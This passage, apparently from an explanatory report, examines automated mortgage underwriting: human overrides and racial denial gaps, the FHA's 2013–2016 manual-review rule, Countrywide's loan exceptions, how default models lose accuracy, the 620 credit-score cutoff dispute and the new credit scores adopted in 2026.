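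Most of those refusals probably had reasons other than a second opinion about credit. An underwriter may find that the applicant's income does not match the documents, the appraisal may come in below the price, or the lender's own overlays may rule out the loan. The records do not isolate the remaining cases, in which a person looked at the same facts and judged the risk differently. Lenders must choose a reason for each denial from a list that includes credit history, debt-to-income ratio, collateral, employment, unverifiable information and an incomplete application, but they need to give only one, and nobody checks that it is the real one.

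The 40 percent approval rate for referred files is evidence that underwriters still make a decision on them. Some of those files had failed on eligibility, since the system checks whether the loan fits the programme as well as whether the borrower is a good risk. For others, an underwriter might excuse a blemish that the applicant had adequately explained. Bhutta and colleagues did not track how these loans performed. At GE in the 1990s, loans approved against the system's recommendation performed badly.

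Lenders deviated from the software less than one might expect when their own money was at risk. Of the loans they still held at the end of the year in which they made them, 77 percent had gone through an automated underwriting system. Of the loans they kept but could have sold through a government programme, about 90 percent had a positive recommendation from the system.

### What overrides do to racial gaps

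The systems are not allowed to use race or a stand-in for it such as neighbourhood, so an override gives a prejudiced lender an opportunity to discriminate. In 2018 and 2019 lenders denied 18 percent of black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants, while the systems did not accept 14 percent and 5 percent respectively. If lenders had followed the software, the gap would have been about 9 points instead of 10.

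The racial gap in the software's recommendations reflects differences in the inputs. Black applicants had average credit scores about 40 points lower than white applicants, higher debt-to-income ratios and smaller down payments. Lenders' overrides also put black applicants at a disadvantage. Among applications the systems accepted, lenders were 1.8 percentage points more likely to refuse black applicants than white applicants with the same observable finances, a large gap given the average refusal rate of 6.9 percent. Among applications the systems did not accept, the gap was 3 points, so lenders were also less likely to override the system in a black applicant's favor.

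How large the unexplained gap looks depends on what the researcher can hold equal. Bhutta and colleagues rebuilt it step by step:

| What the comparison holds equal | Black–white gap in denials |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.6 points |
| Income, loan size, co-applicant, county and month | 8.4 |
| The same, plus credit score | 5.0 |
| The same, plus LTV and DTI in combination with the score | 3.2 |
| The same, plus the lender | 2.7 |
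| The same, plus the AUS answer (only files that had one) | 2.0 |

After detailed controls, the remaining gap was about 1 point for Hispanic applicants and 1.4 points for Asian applicants. The 1996 version of the Boston study, which also used detailed controls, found a gap of about 8 points for black and Hispanic applicants in 1990.

The table explains much of the apparent conflict with another well-known study. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) estimated denial gaps of 7 to 10 points. Bhutta and colleagues object that this estimate does not account for credit scores and other key underwriting factors, and the second row, which also omits them, shows a gap in the same range. The two studies also address different legal questions. Bhutta and colleagues look for disparate treatment, in which a lender treats identical applicants differently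 because of race. Bartlett and colleagues are concerned with disparate impact, in which a lender relies on something correlated with race but unrelated to creditworthiness. A lender can avoid disparate treatment and still refuse creditworthy borrowers under a rule that mostly affects one group.

Taking people out of the process did not eliminate the gap. Bartlett and colleagues found racial gaps in interest rates at both online and traditional lenders. In Bhutta and colleagues' data, the unexplained gap in denials for black applicants was nearly 4 percentage points at fintech lenders, which automate more of the process, and about 2 points at other lenders. If the gap came from biased loan officers meeting applicants in person, it should have been smaller at fintech lenders.

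Lenders' stated reasons suggest that some of the unexplained denials arise after the AUS has returned its result. "Verification" and "incomplete application" account for a substantial share of them, and these problems mostly come up at that stage. A loan officer who chases a missing bank statement for one applicant and not for another can cause such denials without making a credit decision. Survey evidence fits this explanation. On average, 21 percent of borrowers who got a mortgage said that delays had forced them to redo paperwork, and Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to say so than similar white borrowers.

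### Whether stricter lenders know more

Bhutta and colleagues think even the small remaining gaps overstate discrimination, and their argument is also a test of whether lenders' extra denials contain information. They measured each lender's strictness by how often it denied white applicants, compared with other lenders facing similar applicants. The strictest third of lenders denied white applicants about 13 percentage points more often than the most lenient third, though the strict lenders' applicants looked no riskier.

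The unexplained gap for black applicants was 3.8 points at the strict lenders and 0.7 at the lenient ones. Bhutta and colleagues infer that strict lenders hold all applicants to higher requirements that the data do not record, such as savings in reserve, and that minority applicants more often fall short. Strictness and unequal treatment could also go together, because a lender that demands more paperwork gives its staff more chances to help some applicants more than others.

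To check loan quality, the researchers obtained delinquency figures for 48 of the same lenders from Ginnie Mae, the government agency that guarantees securities backed by FHA and veterans' loans. Stricter lenders had fewer loans that fell sixty days behind in the first year. The relationship was weaker but still held after controlling for credit score, LTV and DTI.

So the strict lenders somewhat resemble Reviewer B, because they screened on something that predicted late payment and that three standard numbers missed. But an AUS also considers reserves and other factors, so lenders that add information to those three numbers may not be adding any to the software's rating. An overlay can also be one more cutoff that a computer applies. The result supports using more information about the borrower, whether a person or a computer uses it.

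### The FHA puts the underwriter back

The FHA provided a more direct test when it required human review for one group of borrowers and later dropped the requirement. Most FHA loans went through TOTAL. An "accept" from TOTAL means that the FHA will insure the loan with reduced documentation and no manual underwriting review (RealTrends 2019).

HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05*, dated January 31, 2013, required lenders to manually underwrite every loan where the borrower's credit score was below 620 and the debt-to-income ratio was above 43 percent, starting with cases opened on April 1. Lenders still had to run these loans through TOTAL, but they had to manually downgrade any accept to a refer. The underwriter had to document any strength that justified a high ratio and personally sign the approval. Lenders could no longer enter the software's identifier as the approver.

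That December HUD (2013) published firmer standards for how people should underwrite the files it had sent for manual review. The standards set maximum ratios by credit score, required every manually underwritten borrower to have savings in reserve, and listed the strengths that could justify a higher ratio, with objective proof required for each.

In August 2016 the FHA ended mandatory human review of these loans, so TOTAL could again approve them without an underwriter. Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, used the change to measure the review's effects.

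### Measuring the effect from a pile-up of loans

The method rests on bunching, the tendency of cases to pile up on the favourable side of a cutoff. While the rule applied, a borrower with a score of 610 needed a manual review at a DTI of 44 percent but not at 43 percent. Some borrowers therefore took a slightly smaller loan to stay under the line, and others got no loan. When the rule ended, the first group could move above the line and the second could appear in the data for the first time, so a simple count of high-DTI loans would not separate the two groups.

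To separate them, the researchers needed to know how many low-score loans there would have been at each DTI if the rule had stayed. They estimated this from borrowers whom the rule never touched, who had high scores or had low scores and very low DTIs. If those groups' loans at some DTI grew by 10 percent over the period, low-score loans there should have grown by about 10 percent too. The figures below are invented, but the changes are about the size of the real ones:

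| DTI of low-score loans | Before | Growth among unaffected borrowers | Expected after | Actual after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 41% | 5,000 | 10% | 5,500 | 5,500 | 0 |
| 41–43% | 2,000 | 10% | 2,200 | 1,500 | −700 |
| Above 43% | 1,000 | 20% | 1,200 | 2,800 | +1,600 |
| **Total** | **8,000** | | **8,900** | **9,800** | **+900** |

About 700 of the additional high-DTI loans went to people who would have borrowed anyway, at a lower DTI. The other 900 were new lending, about 10 percent more than expected. The method depends on the unaffected borrowers being a good guide to the others, so the researchers repeated it for a year without a rule change and found the predicted distribution reasonable.

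In the real data, removing the review increased lending to borrowers with low scores by 10.3 percent. Loans below the debt-to-income (DTI) cutoff fell by around 9 percent, and the average DTI rose by 1.3 points.

### More loans at the same default rate

Gao and colleagues then compared how delinquency changed after August 2016 for low-score and high-score borrowers, separately above and below a DTI of 43 percent. The baseline delinquency rate was 5.9 percent, and they found no evidence that delinquency rose more for low-score borrowers in either group. They also found no significant effect when they compared low-score, high-DTI loans with all the others. Delinquency did not rise in the areas where unemployment increased most, or over longer periods that included the COVID-19 pandemic.

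By the earlier test, mandatory review worked like Reviewer A. It prevented many loans without improving the ones that were still made.

The change also led to more loans with both a high DTI and a low score, which are riskier than the average FHA loan. Gao and colleagues estimate that it added 1.1 percent to the dollar volume of FHA lending and raised average delinquency by 1.61 percent. (The May 2024 version gives this as 1.61 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with so small an increase in volume.) To cover the cost, the FHA would need to raise its annual insurance premium by 0.0182 percent of the loan, or about $36 a year on $200,000. Safer borrowers would pay part of that increase.

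Credit also grew more among white borrowers (11 percent) than black borrowers (1 percent), and more among higher-income borrowers (14 percent) than lower-income borrowers (4 percent). In the researchers' model, lenders' approvals account for about a third of the racial difference and demand accounts for the rest, though people short of savings or information may be unable to act on their demand.

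### Did anyone read the files?

The finding that review added nothing holds only if lenders actually reviewed the applications. Lenders had two reasons to turn these applicants away without much thought. Manual underwriting costs money, and it exposed them to suits under the False Claims Act, which the government was using against lenders over bad FHA loans. Flagstar had settled a case over false certifications less than a year before HUD announced the rule. A lender could defend a loan that TOTAL had accepted by pointing to a system the FHA had authorised, but for a manually approved loan it had only the underwriter's signature.

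Several of Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this mattered:

- Lending to low-score borrowers grew by 16 percent at banks and 11 percent at other lenders, which they expect to worry less about regulators.
- It grew more where lenders were less busy. If the rule had mainly overloaded underwriters, the reverse should have happened.
- Existing lenders made 81 percent of the low-score, high-DTI loans after the change, and their denial rates for such applicants fell. New entrants, attracted by the lower cost, were a minor factor.

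Gao and colleagues reply that fear of the regulator can explain the additional lending but not the steady default rate. If underwriters had been picking out the better borrowers, the loans made without them should have defaulted more often. That is a fair answer for the files underwriters did read. But if many lenders refused the whole category, the experience is weaker evidence about the quality of human judgment than about the effect of making someone personally answerable for it.

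Nancy Wallace of Berkeley, one of Bartlett's co-authors, discussed the paper at a Philadelphia Fed conference in slides also titled *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Wallace, 2024). She called it an excellent paper with credible measurement, but listed problems that could make its results harder to interpret. The FHA had introduced a new version of TOTAL in 2012, so the effects of a better model might be hard to separate from the effects of dropping human review. Federal rules on borrowers' ability to pay had also left lenders unsure about DTI until January 2013. And the data omit much of a mortgage's price, including points and fees, which may differ between white and minority borrowers. She also asked what outsiders knew about TOTAL's mathematical structure, the data used to fit it, or its rates of false positives and negatives.

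These doubts apply more to the racial results and the explanation than to the basic count. The 2012 version of TOTAL was in use well before August 2016. But the loans come from years of economic growth followed by pandemic relief, when lenders let many borrowers suspend payments, so the results are untested in an ordinary recession.

### The FHA changes its mind again

 On March 14, 2019, the FHA (2019) announced that from March 18 TOTAL would again send some loans to an underwriter. The stated reason was the growing risk of the loans it insured:

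- Almost 25 percent of home purchase loans in the 2018 fiscal year had a DTI above 50 percent, the highest share since 2000. By January 2019 it was over 28 percent.
- The average credit score had fallen to 670, the lowest since 2008.
- More than 13 percent of new loans in the first quarter of the 2019 fiscal year had scores below 620.

The agency blamed part of the increase on its own 2016 decision. These figures describe borrowers' characteristics, not missed payments, so they do not contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that similar loans performed as before. The two accounts do differ on scale, because if dropping the review added about 1 percent to FHA lending, it can explain only a small part of a trend that involved a quarter of purchase loans.

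National Mortgage News' *Lower FICOs, higher DTIs prompt a change in FHA loan underwriting* described the change as bringing back manual underwriting for certain loans with scores below 620 and DTIs above 43 percent. The FHA referred only to "certain mortgages" that combined several risks, and RealTrends pointed out that the agency had not identified precisely which ones. From 2019, a lender had to submit a file to find out whether it needed manual underwriting, whereas in 2013 it could tell by reading the rule.

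The FHA may not have needed the underwriters to judge loans well. Analysts quoted in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher-Risk Loans in Peril Under FHA’s Revised Policy* (2019) expected that many of the flagged loans would never receive FHA insurance. Requiring human review limits risky lending if lenders would rather drop a loan than review it, and the agency doesn't have to refuse those borrowers outright.

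### Two experiments outside the mortgage market

A randomised experiment can rule out other explanations that rule changes leave open. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) ran one in car lending, comparing loans underwritten by an algorithm with loans underwritten by people. As Gao and colleagues summarise it, the algorithm approved fewer loans and charged higher interest rates, and its loans defaulted less. Its advantage was in the riskier and more complex loans, where human experience might be expected to help most.

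In the FHA market, by contrast, relying on software led to more loans. Incentives may explain the difference. Jansen and colleagues' evidence suggests that people were more lenient than software in loan auctions partly because of conflicts of interest, since a lender's staff can win business by offering generous terms. FHA underwriters may have been stricter than the software because approving a doubtful loan exposed their employer to a lawsuit.

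Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) tested a different arrangement in a randomised experiment that allowed some trade creditors, which are firms that let business customers pay later, to adjust the output of an AI lending model. They reported that this discretion improved later credit outcomes. A supplier is well placed to add useful information because it may know that a customer's orders have fallen sharply before any credit file shows trouble. It also loses its own money if the customer fails to pay. Neither is true of an underwriter who rereads an application for a loan that the lender will sell.

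Gao and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Berg in which human risk managers in banking reduced delinquency.

### Exceptions at Countrywide

The High-Speed Swim Lane at Countrywide removed underwriters from the process. Before that, the company had allegedly used human discretion to make loans that its rules did not allow. In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, accused Countrywide's former chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, and two other executives of misleading investors about the company's risks.

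According to the SEC's *Angelo Mozilo, David Sambol, and Eric Sieracki*, Countrywide had a "supermarket" strategy of matching any product a competitor offered. By the end of 2006 its guidelines were wider than ever. The SEC alleged that they were still too narrow for the growth Countrywide wanted, so the company made more and more loans as exceptions to the guidelines, even though these loans had a higher default rate. Countrywide also depended more than many competitors on selling its loans.

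In a later filing quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2010), the SEC argued that the "exceptions" culture "started at the top" and that Mozilo had often approved loans that violated the company's own credit policies. The executives denied wrongdoing and settled in October 2010 without admitting any, so the claims never went to trial.

An exception is supposed to work like the compensating factors of 1990. The exception loans defaulted more often than the others, which suggests that the borrowers' strengths were either not real or not large enough. A lender could still profit from such loans by charging more for them, or by selling them to someone who did not know how many there were. The SEC's complaint concerned the second possibility, alleging that the executives never disclosed the high percentage of exceptions.

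### When a second look is worth having

Review adds information when the reviewer learns something the software was not given. An underwriter who finds that the pay stubs do not support the stated income, or hears why a borrower missed three payments in 2017, has new facts. A supplier who knows the customer also has facts the software lacks. The strict lenders in Bhutta and colleagues' data probably added information too, to the extent that they asked for more evidence.

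A reviewer who has the same figures as the software and a list of permitted ratios can only repeat the software's calculation, usually less consistently. The FHA's manual standards came close to limiting reviewers in this way. A review like this can still reduce lending, because it costs money and makes a named person responsible for the approval, but a higher cutoff would reduce lending more cheaply and more openly.

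Human review becomes a way around the rules when reviewers are paid for approving loans and someone else bears the losses. The SEC's account of Countrywide's exceptions fits this pattern, and so do the European loan officers who changed the debts recorded for a customer until the rating passed. The number of overrides won't reveal the problem, because an underwriter with real knowledge may also make many. Comparing the performance of overridden loans with that of ordinary approvals will reveal it, if someone does so before the loans are sold.

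Overrides that refuse a loan are harder to audit than overrides that approve one, and mortgage lenders made more than twice as many of them in 2018 and 2019. To find out whether its underwriters were refusing the right people, a lender would have to approve a few of the refused applications at random and see who repaid.

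## How scores lose accuracy when lenders act on them

A model that ranks past loans well can still predict poorly on new ones, even with accurate data, because lenders change how they lend once they rely on a score to decide. Freddie Mac fitted its models to loans that underwriters had approved after reading the files. When lenders stopped reading the files, they used the same models to rate loans approved through a different process.

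### What the old loans had been through

If a lender used to interview applicants and reject some, its old records include only the people who passed, but the data do not record the interviews. Economists call what the lender learned in them soft information, meaning knowledge that an outsider cannot verify, such as a hint that an applicant's employer is about to close. Hard information, such as a credit score or a loan-to-value ratio, can be passed on to whoever buys the loan.

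In an illustrative case, 1,000 applicants have the same score and loan-to-value ratio, and 100 of them would default if they got a loan. Interviews identify 60 of those 100.

| | Lender interviews applicants | Lender relies on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused after the interview | 60 | 0 |
| Loans made | 940 | 1,000 |
| Defaults | 40 | 100 |
| Actual default rate | 4.3% | 10% |
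| Rate predicted from the old loans | 4.3% | 4.3% |

The applicants and the model are the same in both columns. Analysts can refit the model once the new loans start to go bad, but by then the lender may have made loans this way for two years.

Skipping the interviews can make sense for the lender because the buyer of a loan gets most of the benefit, which is also why lenders stopped reading accepted files. If an interview costs $300, a default costs $20,000 and buyers pay the same price for every loan with the same score, the interviews cost the lender more than they save it once it sells more than three-quarters of its loans.

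Borrowers and lenders' staff also adapt to the cutoffs. Some European loan officers reduced a customer's recorded debts to meet a cutoff, and some FHA borrowers took slightly smaller loans to keep their debt-to-income ratio under 43 percent.

A lender can keep too strict a cutoff for years without seeing any sign of the mistake, because it has no payment records for the people it refused. A cutoff that is too loose eventually leads to defaults that the lender can see.

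### Subprime loans from 1997 to 2006

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, looked for this loss of accuracy in subprime mortgages. The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006, which should have weakened lenders' incentive to gather soft information. A January 2009 draft by Rajan and colleagues describes the test and gives the yearly results.

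The researchers fitted a logistic regression, the same type of formula as in a scorecard, to 267,511 home purchase loans from 1997 to 2000. Its inputs included the credit score, the LTV, the interest rate and the type of loan, and fully documented and low-documentation loans had separate weights. The researchers then used these fixed weights to predict how many loans from each later year would default within two years. In the table, the predicted rate is the actual rate minus the average error given in the draft.

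| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Share of defaults not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

The 2006 default rate is probably too low, because the data ended in May 2008, before some of those loans were two years old.

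Between 2001 and 2004, the predicted default rate halved as the average credit score of subprime borrowers in the sample rose from 611 to 639, but actual defaults fell much less. An investor who relied on such a model would have thought the loans were improving while the model was becoming less reliable.

In 1997 the credit score and LTV together explained about 3 percent of the variation in the interest rates lenders charged, so lenders were mostly pricing on something else. By 2006 the two explained about 50 percent. The spread of rates among borrowers with similar scores also narrowed, most of all below 600, where a lender's own knowledge of the borrower should matter most. Rajan and colleagues concluded from these changes that lenders had stopped using information that investors could not see.

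In the 1990s data, low-documentation loans with higher loan-to-value ratios defaulted slightly less often, after the model adjusted for the other inputs. The draft suggests that the interest rate may already have captured some of the risk, and that lenders had examined these borrowers especially closely. If the lenders' scrutiny explains the result, the model predicted lower risk for small down payments because of that scrutiny, and continued to do so after the scrutiny had stopped.

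Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that a statistical relationship observed under one set of rules may not hold after the rules change, because people respond to the change.

### Other explanations for the errors

Falling house prices caused some of the later defaults. To account for this, the researchers refitted the model each year on all earlier loans and added the actual change in each state's house prices over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known. Refitting alone left an average error of 8.3 percentage points for 2005 loans and 15.1 points for 2006 loans. Adding the price changes cut the errors to 4.9 and 6.1 points. House prices explain much of the error on those loans, but not the errors on loans from 2004 and earlier, because national prices did not fall within two years of those loans.

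Low-documentation loans provide a further test because lenders have to find out more for themselves. The average errors for low-documentation and fully documented loans were about equal in 2001 and 2002. By 2006, with yearly refitting, the average error was 20.1 points for low-documentation loans and 9.8 points for fully documented ones. Local conditions are unlikely to explain the gap, since the two kinds of loan were concentrated in largely the same places. For low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, the same method had an average error close to zero.

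Overstated incomes could also have produced this gap, but the two explanations overlap because Rajan and colleagues count undocumented income as soft information. A lender that no longer asks whether a stated income is plausible has stopped collecting that information. The remedies differ because payroll records would have caught an invented salary but would not have shown that the employer was in trouble.

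Borrowers might have found ways to raise their credit scores before applying, in which case the scores should have dropped again soon afterwards. In separate data, such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, whereas the model's errors were largest for those with low scores.

The study's weakest point is its measure of securitisation. The researchers had no figures for individual lenders, so they compared the model's errors with a market-wide trend over ten years in which many other things changed. All the loans in the sample were also securitised, which rules out a direct comparison with loans that lenders kept.

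### Failure after the private buyers had gone

In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, a working paper from the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested whether the problem was peculiar to the subprime boom. Their data covered mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including prime loans, government-backed loans and loans that lenders kept rather than sold. They fitted a separate model to each year's loans and used each model to predict defaults for all thirteen years, which gave 169 comparisons.

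They used logistic regression and a random forest, a machine-learning method that combined the votes of 2,000 decision trees. Both could be very inaccurate for loans from other years. The models also failed on loans made after 2008, when private firms had almost stopped securitising mortgages, so the loss of soft information through private securitisation cannot be the only reason that models fail.

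Kiefer and Mayock's explanation is that the link between what a lender knows at application and what later happens to the borrower changes over time. For example, borrowers with the same score may face very different risks of losing a job in different years. In their data, about 12 percent of loans made in 2007 defaulted, compared with 1.4 percent of home purchase loans made in 2015. A model fitted on the 2007 loans would probably predict far too many defaults in 2015.

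Errors of that kind can go in either direction. Rajan and colleagues expected lenders' behaviour to cause only underprediction of defaults, with the largest shortfall where soft information matters most, and they found this pattern. Both the economy and lenders' behaviour could have caused errors during the boom. A lender that wants to know whether its staff have become careless therefore has to separate their effect from the economy's, which is hard while the loans are still new.

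Fitting the models on a mixture of good and bad years generally made the logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest. In the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, Uday Rajan recommended being extra conservative about default risk after a change in lending practice, since even regulators and rating agencies need time to learn how the numbers have shifted. He said it is hard to recognise the change while it is happening.

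### The dispute over 620

In 1995, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae sent letters telling lenders to look more closely at borrowers with scores below 620. A decade later, the effect of that cutoff was visible in loan records, and economists used it to test whether selling loans made lenders careless.

*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007; final version 2010) examined more than a million subprime home purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. A borrower who scores 621 is hardly different from one who scores 619, and the number of people at each score changes smoothly. Yet there were more than twice as many low-documentation loans just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 also defaulted more often within two years, by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, against an average default rate of 5 percent.

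Keys and colleagues argued that investors used 620 as a rule of thumb when buying loans. If a borrower scored 621, the loan was easier to sell, so the lender checked the application less carefully. For fully documented loans, the equivalent line was 600. The number of loans also doubled at that score, but defaults did not rise significantly, perhaps because the documents left less for a careful lender to discover. Keys and colleagues also studied laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey, which they believed had made loans harder to sell. The jumps at 620 shrank while the laws were strictly enforced and returned afterwards.

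Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, a 2011 working paper published as an article in 2014, agreed that lenders were less careful above 620 but explained it differently. They attributed it to the enterprises, which had told lenders to use the cutoff, and to underwriting software, which spread it further. Such a rule can be sensible even for a lender that keeps its loans. Investigating an applicant costs about the same at any score, but the benefit falls as the score rises, so above some score the extra work isn't worthwhile.

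The two explanations lead to different predictions about sales. If buyers' preferences caused the jump in defaults, the share of loans that lenders sold should also have jumped at 620. Keys and colleagues could not test this with their main data, which contained only securitised loans. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also included loans lenders had kept.

| Evidence | If buyers' preference was the cause | If lenders' own rule was the cause | What Bubb and Kaufman found |
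|---|---|---|---|
| Share of loans sold | Jumps at 620 | Need not jump | No jump at 620 or 660 |
| Lenders' use of the cutoff in 2008–09, when private buyers had left | Should fade | Should continue | Continued |
| Defaults on jumbo loans, which the enterprises could not buy | Jump only if the share sold jumps | Can jump without it | Jumped without it |

Keys and colleagues replied that the enterprises and private securitisers were separate markets, and that combining them had hidden the jump in private sales. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped, because 18 percent of their 2003–07 sample of loans within the enterprises' size limit had belonged to an enterprise at one time and a private securitiser at another. The state laws had restricted risky lending directly, which would change defaults on either theory. Bubb and Kaufman found no effect of the laws on the share of loans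 sold.

In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) used data on both securitised and bank-held loans and again found that securitisation affected how lenders screened subprime low-documentation loans, through the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them.

Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case on the cutoff, because selling loans cannot easily explain a jump in defaults at a point where the share sold does not change. But their result shows only that the 620 line is a poor place to look for an effect of loan sales on lenders' care. Selling loans may still have made lenders less careful, and the evidence from Rajan and colleagues does not depend on the cutoff.

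The dispute matters for oversight because the two accounts call for different remedies. If buyers' demand made lenders careless, lenders should keep part of the risk, as in the 2010 US requirement that securitisers or lenders retain 5 percent of the credit risk on mortgages they securitise. If lenders were following the enterprises' instructions, large buyers could direct how carefully lenders worked through guidelines, contracts and software, and the buyers' choice of cutoff decided which borrowers got closer checks. On either account, an auditor who can check only a few files should start just above the cutoff, where lenders had checked least.

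The jump also gives a rough measure of what closer screening achieved. Suppose lenders make 100 low-documentation loans to borrowers just below 620, of which 5 default, and 200 to borrowers just above it, of which 11 or 12 default. If the applicants on both sides were alike, closer screening below 620 removed about 100 loans, of which 6 or 7 would have defaulted. The rejected applicants were therefore somewhat riskier than average, but more than 90 of them would have repaid.

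### Which loans the lender sells

A lender that knows more about its loans than the buyer does can also choose which ones to sell. Passmore and Sparks (1997) argued in a Federal Reserve paper, *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization*, that automation would make low-risk borrowers cheaper to identify and process but might do little for high-risk ones. In their analysis, this lowered both mortgage rates and the profits of the company that securitised the loans.

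One would expect lower profits if lenders kept the better loans and sold the worse ones. Suppose a lender has 500 loans with a 1 percent chance of default and 500 with a 3 percent chance, and a buyer charges for the average risk of 2 percent. If the lender keeps 250 of the safer loans and sells the rest, the average risk of the loans it sells rises to 2.3 percent. The buyer then has to charge more, which gives the lender a reason to keep more of its safe loans.

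The enterprises' own systems reduced this problem because the buyer received the same rating as the lender. Lenders could then choose which loans to keep only by using information the rating left out. A lender that has stopped gathering soft information has little such information left, so a buyer that sees no sign of lenders keeping the best loans cannot conclude that they are still screening well.

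Rajan and colleagues describe subprime lenders offering baskets of loans and investors picking from them at random, which would also have limited the lenders' choice.

### Borrowers whom scores describe badly

Scores can be inaccurate for some borrowers even when nobody changes their behaviour. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their credit files contain less information, which a different formula would not supply. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise across groups would roughly halve the gaps in mortgage approval for disadvantaged groups.

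A good borrower with a thin credit file gets a score closer to the average for everyone with a thin file. If that average is below the cutoff, the lender refuses good and bad risks alike and never learns which of them would have repaid. Refused applicants also lose the chance to build the credit record that would have distinguished them.

*Credit Scores: Performance and Equity* (Stefania Albanesi and Domonkos Vamossy, 2024) compares a widely used credit score with a machine-learning model of default and finds that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. The model performed better than the score for young, low-income and minority borrowers. This suggests lenders could predict default better from existing credit files, although Kiefer and Mayock's results indicate that a flexible model may also lose its accuracy quickly.

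### New scores in 2025 and 2026

Fannie Mae reportedly ended Desktop Underwriter's minimum credit score of 620 in late 2025. A score of 619 would no longer rule out a loan by itself, and the system could weigh it against the rest of the file. Fannie Mae would also begin to see how borrowers with scores below 620 repay, but only those whom the system accepts and whose lenders have no 620 cutoff of their own.

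On April 22, 2026, federal housing agencies announced that lenders would be able to use two newer credit scores, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, for mortgages. Meenan (2026), in *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac to Accept New Credit Score Models*, reported that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would accept both "effective immediately". ABA Banking Journal's *HUD, FHFA roll out plans for new credit scoring in mortgages* (2026) describes a more gradual start. Approved lenders in a limited rollout could use VantageScore 4.0 for loans they delivered to Fannie Mae, FICO 10T would follow later, and all other lenders had to keep using the older Classic FICO. HUD adopted both new scores for FHA loans.

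The new scores can count rent and utility payments, which could help people with little credit history. They also use trended data, which shows how a person's debts and payments have changed over time. Bill Pulte, the director of FHFA, argued that ten years of paying rent predicts more than an unpaid medical bill from age twenty-one. Rent records could still be misleading if landlords report mainly their reliable tenants, because the model would then learn from an unrepresentative group.

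Fannie Mae also planned to publish FICO 10T scores for loans it acquired between April 2013 and September 2025. Outsiders will be able to compare the new score with actual repayment, which they could never do with Loan Prospector's secret formula. But lenders approved those loans using the old score, so the data leave out people who could not get a loan because of it, and a better score should make the most difference for them.

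Neither account of the announcement makes clear whether a lender with access to more than one score may use the most favourable one for each borrower. Suppose a borrower's true risk corresponds to a score of 600, and each of two scores is equally likely to be 20 points too high or too low. With one score, the borrower has a 50 percent chance of showing 620. If the two scores' errors are independent and the lender can pick the higher score, the chance is 75 percent. Real scores draw on the same credit files, so their errors overlap and the gain would be smaller. Even so, loans that a lender labels 620 this way would default more often than the 620 loans the buyer used to set its prices.

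The agencies also announced new pricing for the new scores, which could correct for this on average. Lenders that pick the higher score every time would still pay too little, and lenders that use one score consistently would pay too much. The enterprises could avoid the problem by requiring each lender to use one score for all its loans, or by collecting both scores and setting the price themselves.

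The Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents lenders, wants the enterprises to require a score from only one credit bureau, instead of all three, for borrowers with strong credit. Unless the rules specified which bureau to use, a lender could similarly choose the report it expected to show the highest score.

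## Automated underwriting in the housing boom and the 2008 crisis

Subprime loans made in 2005 and 2006 defaulted far more often than models had predicted, and those defaults helped set off the financial crisis. Automated underwriting could have contributed by letting people borrow more, which would push up house prices, or by accepting borrowers whom a human underwriter would have refused. Economists have found decent evidence that it raised house prices in the 1990s. The evidence that it let through the loans that ruined investors is much weaker, because most of the worst loans reached investors without passing through Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac.

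### How much more a household could borrow

Loan Prospector reportedly approved debt-to-income ratios (DTIs) as high as 72 percent, twice the customary limit of 36 percent, though in the first years mostly for borrowers with offsetting strengths. By 1999 both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were buying high-DTI loans in a much broader set of cases. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could not trace how the limit changed in between because mid-1990s mortgage data are too sparse.

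Their main data, the reports that lenders file with the government, did not include the DTI in those years, so they used the loan-to-income ratio (LTI), which is the loan amount divided by the borrower's yearly income. They then worked out which LTI matched the old limit.

The calculation starts from typical costs in 1995. Property tax came to about 1.3 percent of a home's value each year and insurance to 0.45 percent. If the loan is 80 percent of the home's value, these two costs equal 1.75 ÷ 0.8, or about 2.2 percent of the loan. Payments on a thirty-year mortgage at 8 percent interest add 8.8 percent of the loan each year. Housing therefore costs about 11 percent of the loan annually, which gives:

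DTI = 11 × LTI + other debt payments as a percentage of income

A household that borrows 2.5 times its income spends 27.5 percent of that income on housing. If payments on other debts take another 8.5 percent, the total reaches the old limit of 36 percent. About three-quarters of recent home buyers spent 8.5 percent of income or less on other debts, so the old limit began to stop people with fairly heavy debts when they borrowed roughly 2.5 times their income.

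The formula also shows what a looser limit was worth. Take a household with the same debts and an income of $48,000 a year, which is what the couple from 1990 earned:

| DTI limit | Largest loan as a multiple of income | Largest loan |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2.5 | $120,000 |
| 50% | 3.8 | $181,000 |
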